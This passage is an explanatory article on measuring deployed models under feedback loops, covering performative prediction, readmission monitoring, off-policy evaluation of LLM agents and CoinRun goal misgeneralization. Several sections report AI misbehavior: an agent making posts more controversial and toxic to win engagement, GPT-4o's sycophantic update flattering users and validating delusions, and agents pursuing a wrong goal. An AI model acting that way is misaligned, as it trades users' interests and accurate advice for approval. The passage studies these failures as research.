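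If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most εβ/γ. When that factor is one half, ten rounds cut the distance at least a thousandfold. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In one counterexample, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Traffic could behave a little like this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation service that recommends the fastest way home from a concert, which then becomes slow because so many drivers take it.

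Kehrenberg and colleagues also point out that the basic theory assumes the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first ever deployed. Pharmacists who caught last month's version making a serious mistake would probably treat this month's version differently, even if it were perfect. Some extensions of the theory let the data depend on the whole history of deployments, but then a developer has even more to learn about how people react.

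### A flat line on the dashboard

A log collected under one model samples only the data distribution that results from deploying that model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that such data generally give no information about how any other model would perform after deployment. A developer can check stability by collecting current data, training a new model on them and seeing whether it does better than the deployed one. Checking optimality is much harder because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the developer must compare the deployed model with every other possible model, each on the data that would result from its own deployment.

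When the metrics on a dashboard stay steady through several rounds of retraining, the team has evidence of a stable point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe. The metrics could be steady because the assistant serves its users well, or because the people it served badly have left and the rest ask only what it can answer.

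Farina and Perdomo's result suggests that flat lines will be common. *Regret* is the difference between the total loss of the models a developer used and the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a developer updates models with any such algorithm and then picks at random among all the models produced, the mixture is stable to within the average regret. Gradient descent, a standard training method, has no regret when the loss is convex, and quadrupling the number of rounds halves the shortfall from stability. In the example where forecasts alternate between 0 and 1, retraining on the entire history instead of the latest round brings them close to one half, which is also the optimum.

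The proof assumes nothing about how people respond to the models. Farina and Perdomo welcome this because it helps explain why ordinary training methods tend to prevent runaway feedback. But if updates lead to stability however strongly people react, then stability in a log is poor evidence that they react weakly.

The pharmacists' assistant shows what this can cost. In the earlier example, pharmacists checked 70% of replies and the harm rate was 3.7 per 10,000 conversations: 1 when somebody checked the reply and 10 when nobody did. Suppose the company then builds a version that halves both rates. Using the checking rate in its log, it forecasts

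0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.85 per 10,000

But pharmacists notice that the new version is rarely wrong and start to check only 30% of its replies. The actual rate is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.65 per 10,000

Nearly all of the improvement has disappeared. The company measured the old version correctly and was right about how much better the new one was, but its log recorded only how people reacted to the old version.

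### When a warning prevents the event it predicts

Some models are meant to change the outcomes they predict. For example, a hospital may predict which patients will soon be readmitted so that its staff can prevent those readmissions, and when they succeed, the predictions look wrong.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a clinician either books a follow-up appointment within five days or sends the patient home without one. If clinicians trust the model, they book follow-ups mostly for patients with high predicted risk. Fewer of those patients are then readmitted, so the model's warnings look less accurate than they were.

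Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 400 would return without a follow-up, and a follow-up prevents half of all returns. Clinicians book follow-ups for 900 of the patients, chosen without regard to their health. The log then records 180 returns among those 900 and 40 among the other 100. The total is 220 returns, or 22%, compared with 40% if no one had received a follow-up. If a second hospital read the 22% as the model's accuracy but had no staff for follow-ups, it would see about 40% of similar patients return.

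The fix that Feng and colleagues describe is to decide which causal quantity to monitor and then weight the data accordingly. Here the quantity is the return rate that flagged patients would have without follow-up. One in ten flagged patients went without, so each of them stands in for ten:

40 × 10 / 1,000 = 40%

This technique is called inverse propensity weighting. If the hospital chooses treatments at random with known probabilities, the weights are correct by design. With ordinary records, the hospital has to estimate the weights, which may require a separate study of how clinicians respond to the model before monitoring can begin. The hospital also has to make two assumptions.

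*Positivity* is overlap applied to treatments, meaning that every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving each one. If clinicians booked follow-ups for all 1,000 flagged patients, there would be no flagged patients without follow-ups, and so nobody to weight. Feng and colleagues note that more accurate models are more likely to cause this problem.

*Conditional exchangeability* requires that, among patients with similar records, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared. Suppose clinicians can see at the bedside which patients are frail, which the records don't show, and they leave only the healthiest 100 without a follow-up. If 20 of those patients return, the weighted estimate is 20%, half the true figure. The hospital cannot verify conditional exchangeability from its observational records.

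Feng and colleagues compared several monitoring procedures in twelve simulated settings where patients' true risk rose after the 500th patient. The naive procedure, which used the raw figures, was the fastest to raise an alarm when risk rose for everyone, but among the slowest in other settings. It was fastest partly because the model's apparent accuracy had already fallen when clinicians began acting on its predictions. The best procedure that accounted for treatment looked for subgroups in which the predicted risks were too extreme. It doesn't need weights or the positivity assumption, though with ordinary records it still needs the exchangeability assumption. Randomizing treatment sped up detection only when risk rose among patients with follow-ups, who were the minority.

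A simpler approach is to monitor only untreated patients, whose outcomes treatment has not altered. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this can work if the hospital compares outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk, and if there is either exchangeability or a selection bias that stays constant over time. Suppose the model gives a group of patients a 30% risk, but only 25% of the untreated ones fall ill because clinicians spot and treat those at highest risk. If the five-point gap never changes, a rise from 25% to 35% among the untreated means that the group's risk has risen ten points, and the hospital can detect this rise without knowing the true level.

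Clinicians' behavior can change during deployment. The 2022 paper cites a study of TREWS, an alert system for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), which found that clinicians' likelihood of engaging with an alert depended on their earlier experiences with the system. In simulations, when clinicians trusted a model too much, its decline took longer to detect because few high-risk patients went untreated.

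The same problem arises when a reviewer blocks risky replies from a chat assistant. Blocked replies never reach anyone, so the company can't learn from later harm whether the reviewer was right. It could have pharmacists judge a random sample of blocked replies without sending them to users. That would show how many of the replies were wrong, but not how many of those errors a busy pharmacist would have caught.

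### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

A developer may not know whether a prediction affects the outcome it predicts. Comparing what happens after positive and negative predictions won't show whether it does, because the people who receive positive predictions already differ from those who receive negative ones.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test called OP-AB (outcome performativity A/B detection). It randomly assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 with equal probability, records the outcome, and compares the two groups' outcomes using a standard statistical test. Because the assignment is random, a significant difference in outcomes is evidence that the predictions caused it. The developer can run the test while collecting training data, before there is a model to deploy.

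Gower-Winter and Krempl also derive the number of cases each group needs. If the outcome occurs at rate α₀ after one prediction and α₁ after the other, then at the usual 5% significance level

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

N is about 190 for rates of 50% and 60%, and about 11,500 for rates of 0.1% and 0.2%. These are minimums. Because the formula is based on average results, a test of this size would miss the effect about half the time, and an 80% chance of detection would take roughly twice as many cases. As the two rates approach each other, N grows without limit. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects that are too small to detect with a given number of cases. In their simulations, ten cases per group were enough to detect very large effects, but even 10,000 were too few when the rates were almost equal.

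They also tried the test on real data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had randomly placed recommended items on the left, center or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not detectably in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect for men was negligible, and the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. Position on a page is also a rough substitute for a prediction, so the result is better evidence that the test works on real records than that predictions change behavior.

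A negative test result doesn't rule out performativity. If a warning helps half of the patients and harms the other half equally, the effects cancel out and the test doesn't detect them. The test also takes longer when outcomes are delayed. In a hospital, it could require giving clinicians random risk scores, which few ethics boards would allow. Randomly withholding an optional warning would be easier to defend.

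Predictions can also change which cases turn up later. Ordinary drift detectors signal that data have changed but don't distinguish the model's influence from other causes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that tests for this influence by imposing predictions in a checkerboard pattern. Cases in adjacent ranges of a feature get different predictions, which swap after a set period. If the number of cases in each range rises and falls with the predictions, the predictions are probably the cause. The method worked well on simulated streams, but it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs where predictions had no effect. It also became less sensitive as the ordinary model handled more of the cases.

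### Language models and their users

A language model with frozen weights can still be part of a feedback loop, because its earlier outputs can return as inputs. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Pan, Jones and colleagues gave the example of an agent that writes posts to attract attention on Twitter. The agent reads its previous posts and, without any retraining, makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. They concluded that tests on fixed sets of prompts miss such effects, because the model's earlier outputs cannot change the prompts that follow.

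Users can change too. Much of the recent work concerns sycophancy, which Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) define in *AI Sycophancy* as a conversational agent's tendency to align its output with a user's preferences, beliefs or self-image, often at the expense of accuracy. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports two experiments on people in conflict with someone else. Those who had talked to a sycophantic AI were more convinced they were right, less willing to apologize or change, and more likely to say they would use the AI again.

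If people act on that last intention, a growing share of the conversations in a sycophantic assistant's log will come from people who enjoy agreement, and its satisfaction scores will rise. The experiments measured what people said at the end of a session, so they don't show how large this effect would be after months of use.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

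Before release, the updated model did well in offline evaluations, which test it on prepared material. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their feedback and usage with those of other users. The users who received the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds that the version that won the A/B tests did so because users returned more often, and that the team in charge of the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic.

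The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. Approval was therefore part of both what the training rewarded and what the A/B test measured. A model that had become better at winning approval would do well on such a test whether or not its advice was sound.

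The GPT‑4o sycophancy episode was mostly a failure to measure the right thing, and OpenAI does not show that the update changed how people behaved. But there was also a slower kind of feedback. OpenAI writes that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

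The episode also supports the case for monitoring, which revealed within days a problem that the tests before release had missed. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day.

### When frequent re-measurement is enough

Most deployments probably change their users only a little. If so, a developer may be able to keep measuring without a theory of feedback.

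The mathematics partly supports this view. Under assumptions similar to those for retraining, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between any stable point and any optimum is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the data. When ε is small, steady monitoring metrics therefore indicate a model close to the best available. In the coin example with ε = 0.01 instead of 0.25, the static solution is 0.200, the stable point 0.202 and the optimum 0.204, so ignoring the feedback would barely increase the loss.

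There is also some practical support. The 2022 paper by Feng and colleagues applied its method to a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery. A version that nobody updated triggered an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, whereas a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. A second example comes from OpenAI's GPT-5, whose system card lists less sycophancy among the model's advances. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of the release, quotes the measurements. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The two measures are not identical, but the drop on fixed messages was close to the drop in real traffic. However, people in an early test had little time to adapt.

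Re-measurement works if people's behavior changes little between measurements. Suppose pharmacists check 99% of replies at first and 70% six months later, and the harm rate climbs from 1.1 to 3.7 per 10,000 conversations as a result. The rate rises by less than half a case per 10,000 each month, so last month's figure is never far out of date. But the company also needs enough data to detect the rise. With a million conversations a month, it would expect about 109 harmful ones in the first month and about 150 in the second, a noticeable difference. With 10,000 a month, it would expect one in the first month and perhaps four in the sixth, which could easily be chance. The company would do better to track how often pharmacists check replies, since a few hundred observations would reveal that decline.

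The product also has to stay the same long enough for people to react to it. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an online essay, counts 92 changes to the coding tool Claude Code in October 2025, about three a day. If users take weeks to adapt, a month of that tool's logs mixes their reactions to dozens of versions, and no version is in use long enough for its D(θ) to appear.

Even frequent measurement fails if it leaves out the outcome that matters, as when thumbs-up ratings are used to measure the quality of advice or a follow-up appointment hides a patient's risk. It also fails if the harm done between measurements is unacceptable. OpenAI could recover from a few days of flattery, but a few days of wrong prescriptions might kill someone before the next report was due.

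Each new measurement describes the deployment in which it was made. For the pharmacists' assistant, re-measurement could support a forecast for hospitals that already use it, as long as their staff adapt slowly. For other hospitals, the company could release the assistant to a few sites at a time and record at each stage how often people check replies and which questions they stop asking. Repeating this with every new version would show how people react to several models, and the company would begin to learn the shape of the distribution map instead of its value at a single point.

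## Why logs of one agent say little about another

People take weeks or months to adapt to an assistant, but an agent changes its own inputs within a single task, because each action affects what it observes next. Suppose the pharmacists' assistant can now enter prescriptions. It opens a patient's record, reads the list of allergies, looks up a drug interaction, reads the result, and continues for perhaps 50 steps. The log contains only the screens that followed from those choices, so nobody can tell from it what the assistant would have read or done next if it had opened the laboratory results at the third step.

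A company can test a new chat model by giving it single questions from the old model's logs. For an agent, the company can reuse only the opening instruction, because once the new model takes a different action from the old one, the log contains no next observation to give it. The company can't rely on its chat records either, because good behavior learned in chat may not carry over when a model acts as an agent.

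### Reweighting the logged runs

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, based on everything the agent has seen and done so far. *Off-policy evaluation* uses logs from an old policy to estimate the average result of a new one.

Suppose for simplicity that each task involves one decision, whether to check the patient's allergies. The old agent checked in 200 of 1,000 logged tasks. Harmful prescriptions followed in 2 of those 200 tasks and in 40 of the other 800, or 4.2% overall. The new agent checks 80% of the time instead of 20%, so each logged task with a check should count 0.8/0.2 = 4 times. Each task without one should count 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times. The estimated harm rate for the new agent is

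(2 × 4 + 40 × 0.25) / 1,000 = 1.8%

This method is called importance sampling, and the numbers 4 and 0.25 are importance weights. It is a general form of the inverse propensity weighting used for the readmission warnings. For a run of T steps, the weight is a product of one ratio per step:

w = [π_new(a₁ | h₁) / π_old(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T | h_T) / π_old(a_T | h_T)]

Here a_t is the action at step t, h_t is the history up to that point, and π gives the probability of the action under each policy. If Yᵢ is the outcome of run i, the estimate from n logged runs is

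V = (1/n) × Σ wᵢYᵢ

The developer doesn't need a model of the hospital's software or staff. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* that the probabilities of the environment's responses cancel out of the weights because they are the same under both policies. That sameness is an invariance assumption. If the new agent also moves to a different hospital, the weights don't correct for the move.

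Importance sampling needs three further assumptions. One is overlap in actions, meaning that the old agent must have had some chance of taking any action the new one might take. Where it had none, more logs from the same agent cannot fill the gap, as Li, Bi and Ding (2026) explain in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*. In *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of importance weights across the sciences, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) note that a single step with zero probability under the old process leaves the weight of the whole run undefined.

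The developer must also know how likely the old agent was to take each logged action. A language model computes such probabilities whenever it writes, but recovering them afterwards can be hard. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared a model with an identical copy of itself. Every weight should have been 1, and the log as informative as fresh data, but by a standard measure it was only 26% as informative. Landesberg and Narayan suspect the cause was mismatches in how the software split text into tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or randomness in the provider's service.

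Finally, as with the readmission warnings, we must assume that no hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome. This assumption is easier to satisfy for agents than for doctors, because if the log contains the agent's full input, nothing else except chance can have influenced its choice. The assumption fails if the operator deleted part of the input for privacy, or if a pharmacist took over some steps for unrecorded reasons.

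*Doubly robust* estimators add a model that predicts the outcome of each action. They start with its predictions for the new agent and add the weighted average of its errors on the logged actions. If the model predicts 3% harm and the weighted errors average −1.2 percentage points, the estimate is 1.8%. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the outcome model or the weights are right. But when the weights are poor, the correction mostly adds noise, and the estimate depends on predictions that nobody can check for actions missing from the log. Landesberg and Narayan expected doubly robust methods to be the most accurate at ranking five model configurations. The best doubly robust method ordered 94.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for a simpler method that had each model write fresh replies.

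### How the weights collapse

A run's weight is the product of the ratios at each step, so small differences between two agents compound over a long task. If the new agent is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each action in a 50-step run, that run's weight is 1.5⁵⁰, or about 6 × 10⁸. In a log of a million runs, that run would outweigh all the others combined.

More likely, the log contains no such run. The weights average 1 over the old agent's possible runs, so runs with a weight of 600 million can make up at most one in 600 million of them. The new agent might take such paths routinely, and the estimate would omit them without warning.

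Statisticians measure the damage by the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of fresh runs of the new agent that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In a large sample, this is about n divided by the mean squared weight. Chen and colleagues show that if the ratios at different steps are independent and follow the same distribution, the mean squared weight is the mean squared ratio for one step, raised to the power T. A modest change in behavior can make the one-step value about 1.2. This happens, for example, if an agent that used to choose between two actions with equal probability now picks one of them 72% of the time.

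| Steps per run | Sample shrinks by a factor of | What a million logged runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 833,000 fresh runs |
| 5 | 2.5 | 402,000 fresh runs |
| 10 | 6.2 | 162,000 fresh runs |
| 50 | 9,100 | 110 fresh runs |
| 100 | 83 million | Less than one fresh run |

Even with no failures, 110 fresh runs would show only that the failure rate is at most about 2.7%. Real agents can differ far more than this. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of agents on four benchmarks, including web shopping and simulated household tasks, and found that the weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

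#### Coverage of written text

The table treats each step as one choice from a short list, but a language model's action is a piece of text that may run to hundreds of tokens. Landesberg and Narayan define coverage as the share of the old model's replies that fall in the region typical of the new model, which they draw so that it contains 90% of the new model's own replies. Their result has the form

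coverage ≤ exp(−c × L × δ)

L is the length in tokens, c is a positive constant, and δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token, which measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ. With δ = 0.03 and 500 tokens, L × δ is 15, so if c were 1, coverage would be at most about three in ten million. In simulations with moderate or large differences between the models, coverage fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400, even though the researchers knew the weights exactly. The derivation treats tokens as independent draws, which they are not in real text, so it is better support for the general pattern than for any particular figure.

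Coverage was higher in their test on real replies, at 19% to 49% for the three configurations that differed from the logged model, but still too low. The logs held one model's replies to 4,961 prompts from a public chat site. Changing only the system prompt cut the effective sample to 0.6% of the log. A statistical method for smoothing the weights raised this to 95%, but across the whole test, estimates with smoothed weights ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A high effective sample size means that no handful of replies dominates the estimate, but the log can still lack replies like the new model's.

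#### Weighting situations instead of whole runs

Because different paths can lead to the same situation, Li, Bi and Ding avoid multiplying ratios along the path. They weight each logged step by how often the new agent would be in that situation and take that action, relative to how often this happened in the log. These weights need not grow exponentially with the path's length, but they assume that the current situation contains everything that matters for what happens next. This is nearly true of a chess position, but it may not be true of a hospital screen, because an error made three screens earlier may no longer be visible.

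Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, proves how costly hidden information can be. In the example, an agent moves along one of two lanes that look identical, and only the final reward depends on the lane. An unknown feature of the environment decides which lane the agent enters if it goes straight ahead at the first step. At any step, it can instead use a gate that puts it in a known lane. The new agent always goes straight, so its result depends entirely on the unknown feature. A logged run is informative about that feature only if the old agent never used a gate, and the share of such runs is

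(1/3) × (2/3)^(H − 2)

where H is the number of steps. With 24 steps, this is about one run in 22,000.

The usual checks would not reveal the problem, because the old agent takes every action with a probability of at least one in six and, from the second step on, is in each lane at least a third of the time. Yet even for the best possible estimator, the number of logged runs needed for a 90% chance of the right answer rises from 43 for four-step runs to 143,982 for 24-step runs. Seven fresh runs of the new agent would be enough at any length. Jajoo verified the main proofs with Lean, a computer proof checker.

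The old agent's choices in this construction depend on its history, as a language-model agent's do. Reloading a patient's record could act like a gate. If it erased the effects of an early mistake, logs of an agent that often reloads the record would be a poor guide to an agent that never does. Jajoo built the example as a worst case, so ordinary logs may be a better guide. Still, the theorem means that a developer cannot justify an estimate just by showing that the old agent visited every state and tried every action.

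### Forking live runs: the Replay Gap

Some developers don't use the weights. They want to save money by switching between cheap and expensive models during a task, and they test the switching rule on logs. At the point of the switch, they substitute the other model's recorded output and assume that the rest of the run would have gone as logged. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how wrong this assumption is by running the alternatives.

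The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and the agent had up to 50 steps to fix each one by typing commands. Gonuguntla used two models, with about 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. After one model finished a task, Gonuguntla forked its run 30% and 70% of the way through. Each branch started in a fresh copy of the software environment, where the earlier commands were repeated, and the model continuing the branch received the same history. The other model continued one branch, and the original model continued a control branch to show how much a run changes through randomness alone. The copied environments closely matched the originals, as all but one of the 11,702 repeated commands returned the same status code as before.

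The experiment had about 900 runs. The table shows how much of the later work changed, measured by edit distance between the two lists of commands, and what share of the logged states after the fork still applied.

| Switch | Fork point | Later actions rewritten (control) | Replayed states still valid (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large model | 30% | 94% (67%) | 3% (27%) |
| Small to large model | 70% | 75% (49%) | 34% (63%) |
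| Large to small model | 30% | 90% (23%) | 8% (74%) |
| Large to small model | 70% | 61% (16%) | 39% (86%) |

After an early switch, about three-quarters of the runs diverged at the first action. The small model also often diverged from its own earlier run, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, which Gonuguntla attributes to the low-precision format it ran in. Switching from the large model to the small one is therefore the cleaner comparison, and in that direction an early switch raised the divergence rate 66 percentage points above the control's 23%. Later switches changed less because the new model took over work that was already done.

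Switching models also changed the task's outcome in five branches. The outcome changed in none of the 359 control branches.

Gonuguntla then used the logs to predict whether each switched run would succeed, based on how the second model had done when it worked on the same task alone. The predictions were right 97% to 100% of the time, but almost every run failed, so predicting failure was nearly always correct. In the five cases where the predicted or actual result was a success, every prediction was wrong. Three runs that were predicted to fail succeeded, and two that were predicted to succeed failed. Always predicting failure would have got two of the five right. A safety team that forecasts rare failures has the same problem, since a method can be right in 97% of cases and still miss every failure.

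These results come from one benchmark and two small models of the same family, which solved only 0% to 3% of the tasks on their own. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and Gonuguntla claims only that the errors are all in the same direction. The divergence figures are better supported, but they use a strict measure that compares exact command strings. Two different commands that list the same folder count as different, and every state after the first difference counts as invalid. Two capable agents could reach the same correct fix by different steps, so their outcomes might agree far more often than their commands.

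The experiment tested plain replay, not importance sampling, which is meant to correct for such differences. But Gonuguntla argues that importance sampling would work poorly here, because its probability ratios are far from 1 as soon as the models switch, and the possible commands are so varied that the old model gives almost no probability to most of the new model's commands.

### What can stand in for overlap

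#### Learned simulators

If the log contains no response to a new action, a model of the environment can supply one. Liu and colleagues train such a *world model* on logged runs. It generates the next observation, the new agent acts on it, and the two alternate until the task ends. They tested it on agents after replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of their actions with random ones. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings averaged 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. Importance sampling scored −0.61 and a doubly robust method −0.15, even though the researchers gave both methods the old model's action probabilities.

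Most of these rankings contained only five agents, and one correlation had an interval from −0.91 to 1. Telling an intact agent from a random one is also easier than comparing two successive releases. The method was tested on ranking, not on absolute values, and it has no bound on the total error, which can build up from step to step. A company could use it to help choose between two agents, but not to show that either fails less than once in a thousand tasks.

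A language model can also simulate the tools, as OpenAI has done to forecast how new models will behave. Such a simulator has no access to the real contents of a database. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) states this limit in its instructions for grading simulated command-line tools, under which session-specific details need only be reasonable and correctly formatted. A simulated patient record may be reasonable and still omit an allergy that makes a prescription dangerous.

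Several groups have started to test the simulators. *MCP-Persona* (2026) rebuilds the exact state before each logged tool call, so that a wrong response must come from the simulator's logic and not from missing data. *EnvSimBench* (2026) checks simulators against answers verified by a program, so it doesn't rely on one language model to judge another. In *Gecko* (2026), a language model judged whether agents had completed their tasks. It correctly identified 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones. With both kinds of tools, it correctly identified 87.5% of failures and mistook the other one in eight for successes.

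All of these methods replace overlap with the assumption that the simulator remains accurate in situations that the new agent reaches but the old one rarely did. Tests on logged calls support this assumption only for calls already made.

#### Short horizons and coarse choices

The weights stay manageable when there are few steps and few options. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied a health coach that seven students used. They considered only which tool the coach used, if any, and whether its style was concise or detailed, and ignored the exact wording of its replies. They also evaluated each turn separately. They capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. The log lacked the coach's original action probabilities, so they estimated those from the coach's behavior.

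Always using a tool had the highest estimated average score. But for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, it lowered satisfaction by about 1.4 standard deviations compared with never using one. There were only seven people in four groups, so this result is more a reason to be careful with averages than evidence about such users.

Overlap is easy to achieve for eight combinations of tool and style, but this simplification assumes that differences within each category don't matter and that one turn's choice doesn't affect later turns. Ozolcer and Bae accept this limit and do not claim to estimate long-run value. The second assumption would be hard to defend for an agent that enters prescriptions, because a wrong entry early in a task can affect all the later steps.

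#### Staying close to the logged policy

A developer can also build the new agent so that overlap holds. Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, train an orchestrator, a program that decides which of several models to call next and what each may read. Every update keeps each probability ratio between 1 − η and 1 + η, for a small chosen η, so the mean squared ratio per step is at most 1 + η². With η = 0.1 and 50 decisions, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of at most 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.6, compared with 9,100 in the earlier example.

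Some methods accept an update to an agent only if a high-confidence lower bound on the improvement, computed from fresh runs of the current policy, is above zero. One version of the bound uses an approximation whose error grows with the number of decisions, so longer tasks allow only smaller changes. This is perhaps the most defensible way to use logs of one agent to evaluate another, but it applies only to agents built under a limit on how much each update can change them. A newly trained model has no such limit, and in Landesberg and Narayan's test even a new system prompt was too large a change.

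#### Running the new agent

The remaining option is to collect the missing data. Li and colleagues combine existing logs with a small number of live trials, which they direct towards situations that the new agent would often meet and the old one rarely did. They choose the trials to minimize

Σ d(s, a)² / q(s, a)

where d is the new agent's share of time in situation s taking action a, and q is the corresponding share in the logs and trials together. Suppose that one combination makes up 10% of the new agent's steps but 0.1% of the log. It contributes 0.1²/0.001 = 10 to the sum. If trials make up a tenth of the combined data and spend a fifth of their steps on this combination, its contribution falls to about 0.5. The method improved estimates in two simulated environments and in a driving study based on Waymo's logs.

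Gonuguntla used live runs in another way, by forking. The company could copy the hospital's records into a test system, restore the state at some point in a logged task, and let the new model continue from there. This requires no weights and no overlap in actions, but it assumes that the test system responds as the real one would and that the company can restore the starting point. Software can often be restored almost exactly, but a pharmacist, for example, will still remember a prescription from the original run.

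Forks also begin in situations the old agent reached, so some runs should start from the opening instruction. If 3,000 such runs on representative tasks produced no failures, the rule of three would put the new agent's failure rate below one in a thousand in the test system. The million logged runs in the earlier example could not support that claim because they are equivalent to only about 110 runs of the new agent.

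## Experiments that change one condition and hold the model fixed

A company that has a system for testing new agents can also use it to change the conditions around an agent it already has. If the company runs the same model twice and changes only one condition, any difference beyond chance comes from that condition. The company then observes the effect of do(x) directly and doesn't have to infer it from a log.

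Each of these experiments tests an invariance that a reader of logs would otherwise have to assume.

### Moving the coin

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by trial and error on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every level, so the training record fit both goals. Bellot and colleagues later analyzed this ambiguity in general form.

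The researchers then put the coin in random places and let the trained agents play. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. They think it could be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal can cause very bad outcomes.

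An agent heading for the end wall would have behaved the same way as one that just goes right, so the team made the wall permeable to tell the two apart. Agents reached it 114 times and always passed through and kept going right. The training system also had a second network, the critic, which estimates how promising each situation is. The critic gave its highest scores to positions just before the wall, so using it to predict the agent's behavior would have given the wrong answer.

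A success rate measured under the new conditions can also mislead. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent the same way in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude policy of moving right with random jumps got it in 55.50%, because it often bumped into the coin. With so many levels, the gap of 3.6 points is far too large to be chance. The team attributes it to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and dead ends rather than to pursuit of the coin, because they saw the agent jump endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it. To judge whether a score like 59% shows a partly learned goal, an assessor needs to know what a system with the wrong goal would have scored.

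#### When the goal did carry over

Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that replicated the experiment, describes an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level. In tests, that agent collected coins anywhere in the level, including the four-fifths where it had never seen one. An analyst who insisted on strict overlap with the training conditions would have made no prediction about those positions, and so would have missed a behavior that carried over well.

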